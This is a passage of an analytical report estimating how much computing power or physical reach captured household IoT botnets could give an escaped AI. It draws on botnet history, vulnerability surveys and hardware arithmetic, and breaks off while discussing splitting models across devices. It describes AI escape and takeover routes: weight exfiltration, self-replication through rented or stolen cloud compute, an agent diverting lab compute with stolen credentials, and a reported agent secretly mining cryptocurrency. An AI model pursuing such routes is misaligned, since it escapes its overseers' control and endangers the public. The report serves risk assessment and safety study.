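# Whether insecure consumer IoT devices would give a rogue AI much more computing power or physical reach

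## What the question asks and how to judge it

A consumer Internet of Things (IoT) device is a household product with an internet connection, such as a camera, a router, a TV box, a thermostat or a robot vacuum. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a more exact definition in its *Frequently Asked Questions*: an IoT device has at least one sensor or actuator (a part that measures, moves or switches something) and at least one network interface. Congress adopted this definition in the IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020. Routers don't fit it well because they hardly sense or move anything, but they are commonly called IoT devices, including by US prosecutors. The term excludes personal computers and phones, which matters here because they usually contain the most powerful processors in a home.

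Criminals have long taken over IoT devices in bulk to form botnets, which are sets of captured devices under one operator's control. In outline, software on each device contacts a command server, waits for instructions and carries them out. An infected camera keeps filming, so its owner has little reason to suspect anything. In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted together against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices in total. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) describes how the operators sold access to other criminals, who used the devices for DDoS attacks, which flood a service with traffic from many places at once until it fails. Investigators targeted the internet domains and virtual servers that carried the commands, while the infected recorders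 and routers stayed in people's homes.

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own course outside the control of its developer and operators. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) uses the term similarly, for an AI that has escaped human control and pursues its own goals. Specialists agree less about where loss of control begins. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues compared the published definitions in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (2025) and found that some require superintelligence, while others require only a sufficiently capable machine. They also found that several definitions assume there is no clear way to regain control, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves that possibility open. The question about household devices can be answered without settling these differences, by assuming that a capable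 AI has escaped control and assessing how much more it could do with a few million captured cameras and routers.

### What a rogue AI would need

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, while the leading American companies keep theirs on guarded servers. A rogue AI therefore needs both its weights and hardware to run them on. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that a rogue frontier system (one at the leading edge of ability) would have to smuggle out its weights or recreate them before it could run anywhere else.

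"Somewhere to run them" is a demanding condition, and the reason lies in how a language model writes. It produces one token at a time, a token being a short piece of text, often part of a word. For every token the processor works through the model layer by layer, multiplying by the weights as it goes, and so has to read them out of memory again each time. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, but the next token may call on a different fraction, so all of them must stay within quick reach. For a single stream of text this sets a ceiling:

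tokens per second ≤ memory speed in bytes per second ÷ bytes of weights read per token

A model with 40 billion weights takes up 20 gigabytes when stored compactly, at half a byte per weight. If it uses every weight for each token, its speed is limited by how fast those 20 gigabytes can be read. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, has 32 gigabytes of memory and can read it at about 1.8 terabytes per second, so it can produce at most around 90 tokens per second, faster than anyone reads. With the same weights on a memory card that delivers 100 megabytes per second, each token takes more than three minutes. Over a home connection of 100 megabits per second, each token takes almost half an hour. The model still runs in a sense, but at that speed it would need a working day to finish a sentence, which is too slow to outwit anyone.

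Cameras, gaming PCs and data-centre chips differ on this point by far more than their prices suggest. A cheap camera has a small processor for compressing video and perhaps 128 megabytes of working memory, which would hold less than one per cent of the 20-gigabyte model. A gaming PC can hold all of it. The model's 40 billion weights are roughly the limit that the research group Epoch AI sets for consumer graphics cards of the RTX 5090 generation, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* adopts the same threshold. AI accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, can handle larger models. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022 that newer ones have since overtaken, has 80 gigabytes of memory at over 3 terabytes per second, and servers join eight of them with links fast enough to spread one large model across them all. The largest models need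 more than one such server. A model of ten trillion weights would take up 5 terabytes at half a byte each, nearly filling the memory of eight servers and leaving almost no room to run it.

Besides memory, a rogue AI would need network access, to reach whatever it is trying to influence and to let its copies communicate. It would also need persistence, meaning that it stays in place after restarts, updates and attempts to remove it. To do anything beyond sending messages and moving money, it would need some way to act physically, through machines or people. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on spotting loss of control from public information, lists computing power, labour, finance, energy and physical infrastructure as the things an escaped agent would accumulate. Stix and colleagues use the word "affordances" for the resources and opportunities in an AI system's surroundings that let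 it affect the world, so a captured thermostat is a small affordance.

### The test of added value

How much a few million captured devices would help a rogue AI depends on what it could get elsewhere. If it already rents enough hardware to run a thousand copies of itself, and the devices could run ten more, the gain is one per cent. Those same ten copies would be everything to an AI that had lost all its other machines. A claim that captured devices give an AI leverage therefore has to name a baseline. For most purposes, the sensible baseline is an AI with some money, some skill at breaking into computers, or both, because an AI with neither would struggle to assemble a fleet.

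Rented cloud servers are the obvious alternative to insecure IoT devices. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024), an AI Alignment Forum post, treats self-copying largely as a commercial process in which the AI opens a cloud account, pays for a machine, installs its weights and starts running. If a graphics processor (GPU) costs a dollar an hour and a copy can steadily earn more than that, copies can pay for further copies. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* notes that tests of whether models can copy themselves have included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, because acquiring resources like computing power is a key part of self-replication.

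An AI might also steal accelerator time. *Signals in the Noise* describes a hypothetical case in which an agent inside a major lab passes off its requests for extra computing as legitimate, copies its weights to an outside cloud with stolen credentials, and later funds more capacity with cryptocurrency from bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of software flaws. All the computing in this case comes from professional hardware. Something like this has already happened on a small scale. Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, mentions a Chinese AI agent that secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

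An accomplice could also buy hardware for the AI in a shop. People paid or persuaded to help can carry, plug in, sign for and repair things, which a camera cannot do. Stix and colleagues expect that future, highly advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them further access, so helpers need not know whom they are helping.

Cameras and routers are much easier to break into than a well-run data centre, so there is presumably a range of ability in which an AI could capture many household devices but no data centres. This advantage matters less if the AI can rent computing power instead, which takes only money and an account. An AI in that range could probably get both unless governments and cloud companies had blocked such rentals. Capturing household devices also risks exposure, because botnets attract police and security firms, and each device is one more place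 where somebody might find traces of the AI.

Material leverage means a gain large enough to change what a rogue AI could do, given the other resources available to it. Stix and colleagues sort loss-of-control events by severity and by how hard the harm is to interrupt. People can contain a "deviation" fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is a permanent catastrophe such as human extinction. A fleet of insecure devices that made an easily contained incident hard to contain would be material leverage even if it added no computing power.

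### Host, servant or target

Much of the confusion about IoT devices and AI comes from mixing up three roles that a captured device could play.

An insecure device could host the AI, storing all or part of the model's weights and running them on its own processor. The arithmetic about memory applies in full to this use, which should be compared with running the AI on rented or stolen accelerators.

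Hijacked devices could serve an AI that runs somewhere else. A router can act as a residential proxy, relaying the AI's traffic so that it seems to come from an ordinary home, and a camera can send back pictures. A botnet can flood a website with traffic or earn money to pay for accelerators. Relaying data takes very little computing, so it hardly matters that the devices are weak. Criminals already use botnets in these ways. This is also the role in which the AI's alternatives to hijacking devices itself are cheapest, since people who sell hijacked access would presumably sell to it as readily as to anyone else.

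Or the device could itself be the target because of what it does physically: a lock opens, a heater draws power, a vehicle moves. In a demand manipulation attack, an attacker switches many electrical appliances at once to disturb the power grid. The AI's physical reach would then depend on how many devices there are, what they can do and whether it can command them together. It would not need to leave anything running on them afterwards. The fair comparison is with attacking the power company directly or hiring someone.

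We can infer rather little about one role from evidence about another. Cameras that produced a record-breaking traffic flood may still be unable to run a language model, and their inability to run one would not show that the power grid is safe from attacks using insecure devices.

### Who has voiced the worry and who doubts it

A scenario by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt shows how easily the roles overlap. A user asks a future model to compile everything it can find about physics and leaves it running for weeks. Training has given the model a drive to acquire information, and it works out that more hardware would speed this up. It breaks into machines with GPUs, in modest data centres or very large botnets, until it can host several thousand copies of itself. It also takes over surveillance cameras and messaging servers to gather information, and if it could gain control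 of drones, they would give it a small physical army.

Steinhardt's botnets consist mainly of personal computers, not cameras, and Steinhardt expects many of these computers to have accelerators by 2030. Steinhardt deliberately chose the weaker hardware. The model could have run millions of copies of itself by breaking into its own data centre, compared with thousands on personal computers, but safeguards on central servers would make that hard to do unnoticed. The systems engineers Steinhardt consulted thought a botnet of consumer hardware would run a large model very poorly, with an efficiency loss of around a thousandfold, and found the data centre route more plausible. Steinhardt put the chance that something like this scenario is possible somewhere between 3 and 20 per cent, leaving aside whether any AI would attempt it.

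The discussion under Segerie's forum post bears more directly on the question of added value. Segerie argues that an AI able to copy itself and adapt could become like an endemic virus. Restarting every cloud provider would not remove it, because it could lie dormant on local computers and would need to survive in only one place to spread again. If such an AI could also hide and resist shutdown, Segerie puts the chance of an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control at 60 per cent. In the main sceptical reply, a commenter accepts that a superintelligence could do all this but doubts that AIs around or slightly above human level could. The commenter argues that they would be stuck on the fringes of society, constantly resisting attempts to shut them down, and would have to match the leading labs' rate of improvement despite having far less computing power. The commenter worries more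 about the millions of possibly misaligned models that people will deploy on purpose.

Participants in one thread disagreed about how much of the world's GPU supply rogue AIs could hold. One thought that an AI willing to steal might have more than the labs, and conceivably over 90 per cent of the internet if it were good enough at hacking. Another argued more narrowly that rogue AIs of roughly human level could be difficult to shut down completely, because so many untracked GPUs are on sale or for rent with minimal identity checks. This participant explicitly declined to claim that they could get 5 per cent or more of all GPUs, or as much as a well-resourced legitimate company, and expected the world to shut them out of most of the supply. Another participant had rented three servers of eight H100s each the week before without any identity check. Earlier in the thread, the sceptic had said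 that such an AI's crimes would be hard to stop but that blocking its payments for computing would be relatively easy, which others disputed.

I find the narrower claim the most believable of these, and it weakens the case that a rogue AI would run on household devices. If loose GPUs are that easy to get, an AI has little reason to use cameras. Household devices would matter more in a world that had cut off rogue AIs' access to GPUs, but the sceptic thinks a world organised enough to pause AI development could throttle rogue AIs too. IoT devices are mentioned only in passing, by a commenter who imagines them compromised along with "basically all systems". The commenter compares the result to a major solar flare, a disaster for the digital world, and thinks it would lead to overall loss of control only if robots were also widespread.

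The most official treatment of the physical risk comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025, each with 11 to 14 people. The participants, who included current and former government officials, played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first turn, a cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack, had spread through such systems worldwide and were taking over factories.

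The exercise assumes, rather than tests, that AI agents can seize all these machines. It is informative about what it was meant to find out, which is what a government would want to know and have ready. The players' preferred responses depended heavily on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. In every run, they either doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of connected machines or wanted to know which ones it could switch off selectively. Many also thought that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. But Smith and colleagues report that they thought so because of how far the agents had already spread, which the scenario's designers had decided before the game began.

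## How many consumer devices are vulnerable and how many have been captured

The RAND exercise gave its attackers the machines, but real attackers have to capture them first. Researchers have measured how many devices criminals capture. Published figures for "insecure" and "hacked" devices can differ by a factor of a hundred, because outsiders can't reach every known flaw and many of the devices they can reach have not been captured.

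### What surveys find in homes

The largest academic survey, *All Things Considered* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2019), examined home networks from the inside. The researchers worked with Avast, whose antivirus program for PCs includes a tool for inspecting the home network. When a user starts the tool, it lists and identifies the devices on the network, tries about 200 common logins and checks for around 50 known flaws. The scans from December 2018 covered 83 million devices, including PCs and phones, in 15.5 million homes. Nearly half of the homes (46.8 per cent, or 7.2 million) had at least one known vulnerability.

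Device ownership and security vary widely by region. More than 70 per cent of the North American homes had an IoT device, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of those in South Asia. Kumar and colleagues count printers and game consoles as IoT devices, but not routers. TP-Link was the most common router brand. Under 17 per cent of its routers in North America had a guessable password, compared with nearly half in Eastern Europe.

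The sample has biases, most of which Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. Everyone in it had installed antivirus software on a Windows PC, and nobody knows whether such people are more careful than their neighbours. Avast's tool also told users about the problems it found, and some had presumably fixed them already, which would make these homes look safer than average. Avast sells security software, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper. The survey is also eight years old, and many of those devices will have been thrown away by now.

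The most recent survey comes from the antivirus company Bitdefender and the router maker Netgear, both of which sell protection for home networks. They collected data from about 10.4 million protected home routers between January and September 2026. The average home had 24 connected devices, up from 22 a year earlier (Sugue, 2026, *Smart TVs top connected home security risks, report finds*). Smart TVs accounted for 22.7 per cent of "vulnerability observations", smart plugs for 22.4 per cent and network storage drives for 22 per cent. Almost all of these were publicly known flaws. A likely reason is that household electronics can stay in use for five to ten years, while their makers may supply security updates for only two to four (Pogorelec, 2026, *Smart TVs can harbor unpatched security flaws and track what you watch*).

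The survey's total of 1.2 billion vulnerability observations is a poor guide to how many devices are vulnerable. The homes held roughly 250 million devices, so there were nearly five observations per device, and about ten per television. An old TV with ten unpatched flaws may add as much to this total as ten TVs with one flaw each. Bitdefender's *The 2025 IoT Security Landscape Report* (2025) gives 4.6 billion vulnerabilities in only 6.1 million homes for the previous year. That would be a fall from about 750 per home to 115. Such a large real improvement in one year is very unlikely, so the method of counting has probably changed.

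The same survey's attack figures don't establish how many households were successfully broken into, as Pogorelec notes. Automated scans, in which a program only checks whether anything responds at an address, made up 90 per cent of the attack events. Another 467 million events were attempts to guess a password, but about 455 million of these targeted a service for controlling Windows computers remotely, which has little to do with televisions or plugs. The figures also include attempts that the router blocked.

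*Am I Infected?* (Sasaki, Inazawa and colleagues, 2025) reports very different results from a university survey that checked homes from the outside. People in Japan could use a free website to have their internet connection checked. Of 114,747 users between February 2022 and May 2024, 417 (0.36 per cent) had a vulnerable device and 171 (0.15 per cent) had an infected one. These people chose to visit the site, many after seeing the service on television or in a newspaper. To find infections, the researchers checked whether the user's address had contacted their decoy devices or unused parts of the internet in the past 24 hours, so they could miss malware that was inactive during that time. They could find a vulnerable device only if it responded to connections from the internet and the scanner recognised its model.

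The gap between 46.8 and 0.36 per cent partly reflects different countries and years, but the main reason is probably that one team looked from inside the home and the other from outside. Kumar and colleagues also had some outside data. Only about 3 per cent of the homes they studied were visible from the internet, and a little over half of those, or about 1.5 per cent of all the homes, had a known flaw or weak password. They also compared 500,716 homes with a record of addresses that were scanning the internet on 1 January 2019, a common sign of infection, and found 1,865 matches, or 0.37 per cent. Some of the scanning devices were evidently PCs, since the most frequent target was a Windows file-sharing service, but the comparison would have missed any infected device that didn't scan that day.

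### Mirai

In 2016 the Mirai botnet showed what even this small exposed fraction could do. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, reconstructed its first seven months, mainly by watching a block of 4.7 million internet addresses set aside for research. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact such addresses, so the traffic they receive comes largely from programs searching the internet for victims. Mirai's searches had a quirk that distinguished them from the rest.

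Mirai spread through weak default passwords. Manufacturers had shipped cameras, video recorders and routers with standard factory logins, and many owners had never changed them. Infected devices contacted random addresses, and wherever they found a login prompt, they tried combinations from a list of 62 username and password combinations. Each successful guess infected another device, which joined the search.

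Mirai emerged on 1 August 2016. It infected about 11,000 devices within ten minutes and almost 65,000 within 20 hours. At first the number doubled about every 75 minutes, much slower than in some earlier outbreaks on ordinary computers, such as the Blaster worm, which doubled every nine minutes. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that the infected devices' weak processors and slow connections may have slowed Mirai's spread. The number of infected devices settled at 200,000 to 300,000 in September, briefly reached 600,000 at the end of November, and had dropped to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

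Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had 41.5 per cent of the infections in September. The researchers could identify fewer than a third of the infected devices, and most of those were security cameras, video recorders and home routers.

Mirai's operators used it for DDoS attacks, first on the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs and on OVH, a hosting company. The most famous attack, on 21 October 2016, hit Dyn, a company whose servers translated website names into the numerical addresses that computers need. While those servers were overloaded, many people couldn't reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit or Twitter, even though the sites themselves were working normally.

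Antonakakis and colleagues suspect that the attacker was targeting gaming services. The Dyn servers under attack handled domain names for Sony's PlayStation network, and the same botnet was attacking Xbox and other gaming servers that day. If so, much of Dyn's other business was collateral damage. The researchers compared about 107,000 of the attacking IP addresses with their list of Mirai infections, and 71 per cent matched, so other machines may also have taken part.

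By then there were several Mirai botnets, because the source code had appeared on a hacking forum on 30 September and other people had begun to run their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues collected over a thousand samples of the malware and sorted its command servers into 33 groups that shared no infrastructure. The group that attacked Dyn was not the original one. Judging by traffic at one large American internet provider, those two groups were about the same size at their peak, and the third-largest was around 60 per cent as big. Operators also attacked one another, and 47 of 484 command server addresses were targets of Mirai attacks.

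The peak in November came from one of these variants. It exploited a flaw in the system that internet providers use to manage customers' routers remotely, and it caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom. The company patched its routers soon afterwards, which is probably the main reason infections fell again. Mirai's best-known figure, 600,000 devices, is therefore a brief maximum for many competing botnets combined. Still, a newly exploited flaw in widely used equipment was enough to greatly increase the number of infected devices within days.

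### The botnets since Mirai

The largest botnets of recent years have consisted mainly of TV boxes, the small devices that connect a television to streaming services. In December 2025, The Hacker News reported that a botnet called Kimwolf had infected at least 1.8 million Android-based TVs, set-top boxes and tablets. XLab, the research arm of the Chinese security company QiAnXin, estimated that number by taking over one of the internet domains used to send orders to the infected devices. In January 2026, KrebsOnSecurity reported that Kimwolf had infected more than two million devices and had spread through unofficial Android streaming boxes. XLab also named Badbox, Bigpanzi and Vo1d as botnets with a million or more devices, and says attackers are shifting from routers and cameras to televisions.

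Estimates for the Aisuru botnet are vaguer. KrebsOnSecurity reported in October 2025 that its operators were renting out hundreds of thousands of infected IoT devices as residential proxies. XLab concluded that one group of hackers ran both Aisuru and Kimwolf, because both had spread through the same infection scripts that autumn and were present on the same batch of devices.

The Justice Department's total of more than three million devices covers Aisuru, Kimwolf and two lesser-known botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. Tsvetkova (2026) reports in *US says it disrupted botnets that infected over 3 million devices worldwide* that hundreds of thousands of the devices were in the United States. SecurityWeek's *Aisuru and Kimwolf DDoS Botnets Disrupted in International Operation* lists video recorders, cameras, Wi-Fi routers and unspecified other devices. It is a little odd that the list doesn't name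 TV boxes, since they made up most of the total if Kimwolf had two million of them.

Some botnets are far smaller. ITPro's *2026 in IoT attacks* (2026) describes one, KadNap, that had infected just over 14,000 devices, mostly Asus routers.

| Botnet | Reported size | Main device types | What the number covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai | 200,000–300,000 (September 2016), briefly 600,000 (November 2016) | Cameras, video recorders, routers | Devices active at the same time, across all operators | Antonakakis and colleagues |
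| Aisuru | Hundreds of thousands (October 2025) | Various IoT devices | Devices for rent as proxies | KrebsOnSecurity |
| Kimwolf | At least 1.8 million (December 2025) | TV boxes, smart TVs, tablets | XLab's estimate after taking over a command domain | The Hacker News |
| Kimwolf | Over 2 million (January 2026) | Unofficial Android TV boxes | Reported infections | KrebsOnSecurity |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad | Over 3 million (March 2026) | Video recorders, cameras, routers and others | Combined infections up to that month | SecurityWeek |
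| KadNap | Over 14,000 (2026) | Mostly Asus routers | Reported infections | ITPro |
| Badbox, Bigpanzi and Vo1d | A million or more each | Smart TVs and TV boxes | XLab's rough order of magnitude | The Hacker News |

### Why the counts disagree

Researchers usually observe internet addresses, which are a poor guide to the number of devices. Over seven months, Antonakakis and colleagues recorded Mirai traffic from 55.4 million addresses but never found more than about 600,000 devices active at once. Internet providers regularly give customers new addresses, so a single camera can appear under dozens of them. To avoid counting the same device repeatedly, the researchers included only the addresses that were scanning at the start of each hour.

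Counting addresses can also understate the number of infected devices. Devices in the same home normally share one public address, so three infected cameras in a house can look like one. Over a few hours, this undercount may be larger than the overcount from changing addresses, but over several months the overcount is much larger.

Even a count of real devices can exceed the number that a botnet can use at one time. The total ever infected keeps rising as attackers find new victims, while the number still usable may be falling as people restart or replace their equipment and providers patch it. Some of the 55.4 million addresses belonged to devices that Mirai infected in different months. Officials said that the four botnets had compromised more than three million devices as of March 2026. That is a running total, and the number they could have used on any particular day was probably lower.

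Some devices carried both Aisuru and Kimwolf, so the official total counts them twice if it is the sum of four separate counts. XLab's figure could be too low, because unknown parties took down Kimwolf's command domains at least three times in December 2025 and XLab controlled only one domain, so some infected devices may have been contacting others. On balance, publicity probably pushes totals upwards, since security companies, prosecutors and journalists all benefit more from reporting a big botnet than a small one.

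### Why most vulnerable devices escape capture

Kumar and colleagues' sample contained 7.2 million homes with a known vulnerability, more than twice the official total for the four botnets of 2026. The sample covers only a small part of the world's connected homes, so vulnerable devices worldwide must number in the tens of millions at least, and probably far more. Criminals have had ten years since Mirai to capture these devices, and a rogue AI would face some of the same obstacles that have kept them from capturing more.

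The biggest obstacle to capturing home devices is a side effect of a shortage of internet addresses. The older addressing system, IPv4, has only about four billion addresses, so a household usually gets just one, which the router shares among all the devices in the home. When a laptop requests a web page, the router records which device sent the request and passes the reply back to it. When an unsolicited message arrives from outside, the router has no record of which device should receive it and discards it. Rye, Levin and Beverly (2025), in *Where Have All the Firewalls Gone?*, call this the internet's de facto firewall and argue that it has limited botnets almost entirely to routers, which face the internet directly, and webcams, which routers are commonly set to let outside connections reach.

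This protection is weakening. The newer system, IPv6, has enough addresses to give every device its own, which leaves the device open to strangers unless the router has a proper firewall switched on. Rye and colleagues received replies from 14.9 million addresses inside home networks across 144 countries, and they regard this as a lower bound on what a botnet could find. They reached 11 times as many HP printers as Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, lists for all of IPv4, the older system. A reachable device may still have no flaw that an attacker could use. Every IoT botnet they knew of still operated only over IPv4, so criminals had hardly begun to exploit any vulnerable devices that IPv6 exposes.

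Kimwolf infected about two million TV boxes, even though these normally sit behind the router, so attackers apparently don't have to wait for IPv6. KrebsOnSecurity warned in response that most of what people believed about the safety of their home network was probably out of date. Kumar and colleagues' survey found that 3 per cent of homes were visible from outside, but that figure is no longer a safe upper limit on what an attacker can capture.

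Known flaws also vary greatly in how useful they are to an attacker. In Bitdefender and Netgear's data for 2026, according to Sugue, 3.8 per cent of the weaknesses would let an attacker run code on the device and 5.3 per cent would give them extra privileges. Another 18 per cent would only stop the device from working, which doesn't help anyone who wants to control it. About 54 per cent were overflow errors, in which a program writes more data than fits in the space it has reserved. The result can be anything from a harmless crash to an attacker taking complete control. The share of flaws that would help someone build a botnet is therefore above 4 per cent, and could be several times that.

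The variety of hardware also makes it harder to capture many devices, because an attack on one company's router usually doesn't work on another's. Kumar and colleagues found devices from 14,300 manufacturers, but 100 of those companies had made 90 per cent of the devices, which makes the obstacle smaller. Mirai's creators overcame this variety by using passwords, which worked on many brands, and by keeping the software simple enough to run on several types of processor. Kimwolf's creators presumably benefited because so many cheap TV boxes run Android.

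Attackers who find an easy way in compete for the same devices. Mirai shut down rival malware on the devices it infected, including other versions of Mirai. The operators of one variant kept adding to the list of passwords it tried, but it never captured much of the vulnerable population and ranked 19th of the 33 groups by traffic. A rogue AI that went after the same devices would find many of the easiest ones already infected. It could shut down the existing malware, as Mirai did, but that malware's operators might notice and try to retake the devices.

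Skill may limit attackers less than it used to. According to Bitdefender and Netgear, criminals using AI now need hours instead of days to start attacking a newly discovered flaw. A capable rogue AI could presumably do at least as well, so the largest criminal botnet so far may not be the largest possible.

### How large one fleet could be

A rogue AI's gain depends on how many devices a single controller can command, and the evidence supports a range of roughly 200,000 to 3 million. The lower end comes from Mirai, which had already reached 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September 2016, before its code was released, using little more than a list of factory passwords. The upper end comes from the group that XLab believes ran both Aisuru and Kimwolf. That group probably had between two million devices, the size of Kimwolf alone, and three million, the official total for all four botnets.

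Two million is a sensible working figure within that range because it is close to XLab's estimate for Kimwolf, which has a clearer method than the other recent totals. Ten million is worth trying as a deliberately generous case, to allow for the devices that IPv6 is exposing and for an AI that finds flaws faster than criminals have. Reaching ten million would require capturing the equivalent of two-thirds of the home addresses that responded to Rye and colleagues, a count that includes printers and iPhones.

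The types of device in a botnet change with its size. For a botnet of 200,000 devices, the best historical model is Mirai, which was a mixture of cameras, video recorders and routers. For one of two million, it is Kimwolf, which was mostly TV boxes.

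## How much AI computing a captured fleet could do

TV boxes would be more useful than cameras or older routers to a rogue AI seeking computing power, because a typical box can do at least ten times as much arithmetic per second and has about ten times as much memory. It is still a very weak computer by AI standards.

### One device

Makers of household electronics rarely publish a chip's FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second, but a theoretical maximum can be calculated from the chip's published design. The Allwinner H616, a common chip in cheap Android TV boxes, has four processor cores that run at about 1.5 billion cycles per second. Each core can finish up to eight operations per cycle, so the chip's maximum is about 48 billion FLOP/s. Multiplying the number of bytes the chip fetches from memory at once by how often it fetches them gives its maximum memory speed.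 Real programs usually fall well short of both maximums.

| Hardware | Working memory | Maximum memory speed | Maximum arithmetic speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera (Ingenic T31 chip) | 64–128 MB | Roughly 1–2 GB/s | A few billion operations per second |
| Older router (MediaTek MT7621) | 128–256 MB | 2.4 GB/s | About 2 billion, whole numbers only |
| TV box (Allwinner H616) | 1–4 GB | About 6 GB/s | About 50 billion FLOP/s |
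| Gaming graphics card (Nvidia RTX 5090) | 32 GB | 1,800 GB/s | About 200 trillion FLOP/s |
| Data-centre accelerator (Nvidia H100) | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | About 1,000 trillion FLOP/s |

The two Nvidia figures are for arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, which are less precise than the 32-bit numbers used for the TV box figure. This inflates Nvidia's advantage by a factor of about two, which hardly matters when the H100 is 20,000 times faster than the box. The router chip has no circuits for arithmetic on fractional numbers, so it has to do that arithmetic in software, which is very slow. Newer routers often have processors much like the TV box's.

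A moderate-sized model with 30 billion weights, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, takes up 15 GB and fits on one gaming card. It is at least ten times too big for a TV box with 2 GB of memory, some of which Android uses, and over a hundred times too big for a camera. Even a box with enough memory would be slow, because the chip has to read the weights again for every token it generates. At 6 GB per second, reading 15 GB takes 2.5 seconds, so the limit is 0.4 tokens per second. The same calculation gives a limit of 120 tokens per second for the RTX 5090, a gaming card.

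A TV box can run a much smaller model. A model with one billion weights takes up half a gigabyte, and the box could read it twelve times a second, generating twelve tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. Models of this size can sort messages or hold a simple conversation, but they often make mistakes on tasks with many steps. A rogue AI that relied on its intelligence to stay free would lose most of it by shrinking to fit on a TV box.

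### Adding up the fleet

The total arithmetic a fleet can do is a simple product:

fleet FLOP/s = number of devices × FLOP/s per device × usable share

The usable share is the fraction of the theoretical speed that the AI could get. If it were 100 per cent, two million boxes at 50 billion FLOP/s each would give 10^17 FLOP/s. That is the nominal speed of 100 accelerators rated at 10^15 FLOP/s, such as the H100, or of about 500 RTX 5090s.

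None of these inputs is certain, and the usable share can only go down. Boxes get switched off, their owners use them to watch television, and language models never keep a processor perfectly busy. Changing the inputs by a factor of ten, alone and together, gives these results:

| Devices | FLOP/s per device | Usable share | Equivalent accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 50 billion | 100% | 100 |
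| 20 million | 50 billion | 100% | 1,000 |
| 200,000 | 50 billion | 100% | 10 |
| 2 million | 500 billion | 100% | 1,000 |
| 2 million | 5 billion | 100% | 10 |
| 2 million | 50 billion | 10% | 10 |
| 20 million | 500 billion | 100% | 10,000 |
| 200,000 | 5 billion | 10% | 0.1 |

The last row is roughly Mirai in September 2016. Its devices together would have done about a tenth as much arithmetic as one modern accelerator. The row above it requires about ten times as many devices as Kimwolf infected, each ten times faster than a TV box and running at full speed all day.

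The world's supply of AI chips is far larger. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that around 16 million of these were running. The 100 accelerators in the main example are 0.0005 per cent of the total sold, and the 10,000 in the most generous row are 0.05 per cent.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures chips in H100-equivalents, based on their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so by this measure the fleet might be worth 50 H100s instead of 100. Most of the sales estimates are also uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The fleet is so small that it would be negligible even with these errors.

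A captured fleet's share of the world's AI computing power is also shrinking. Juniewicz and You (2026) found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates in *Data Insights* that Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in its third quarter of 2026. That is about one H100 every four seconds, so Broadcom alone shipped the computing power of two million TV boxes in under seven minutes.

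A rogue AI wouldn't need a large share of world supply to benefit, however. A hundred real H100s would be very useful to one that had no other computing power, because they could run several copies of a very large model or a great many copies of a moderate-sized one. Their rental price is a better comparison than world supply. At two to three dollars an hour each, a hundred H100s cost $5,000 to $7,000 a day, or about a third of a cent per TV box. An AI able to capture two million boxes could almost certainly find that much money, though it would also need someone willing to rent to it.

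Comparing memory speed overstates how much AI work the fleet could do. Two million boxes can together read 12 million GB per second, as much as 3,600 H100s. Memory speed limits how fast a model writes, but an accelerator normally works on many pieces of text at once and uses each weight it reads for all of them. With a model of one billion weights, an H100 can in theory write 500,000 tokens per second in total, while a TV box's processor can compute only about 25. Two million boxes therefore write as much as 100 H100s, which matches the earlier estimate.

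FLOP/s can also overstate what a captured fleet could do, because they leave out how well chips work together. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares AI chips on their memory and the links between them as well as on raw speed. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reports that, by this fuller measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Much of the recent improvement in AI hardware has gone into the kind of memory and chip-to-chip links that separate household devices lack.

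### Splitting a model between homes

If no single box can hold a useful model, several could each hold a piece. A language model consists of layers that run one after another, so the first box can run the first few layers and pass its result to the second box, and so on. After the last box produces a token, the process repeats for the next token. A 15 GB model would need at least 15 boxes, each with a gigabyte of free memory.

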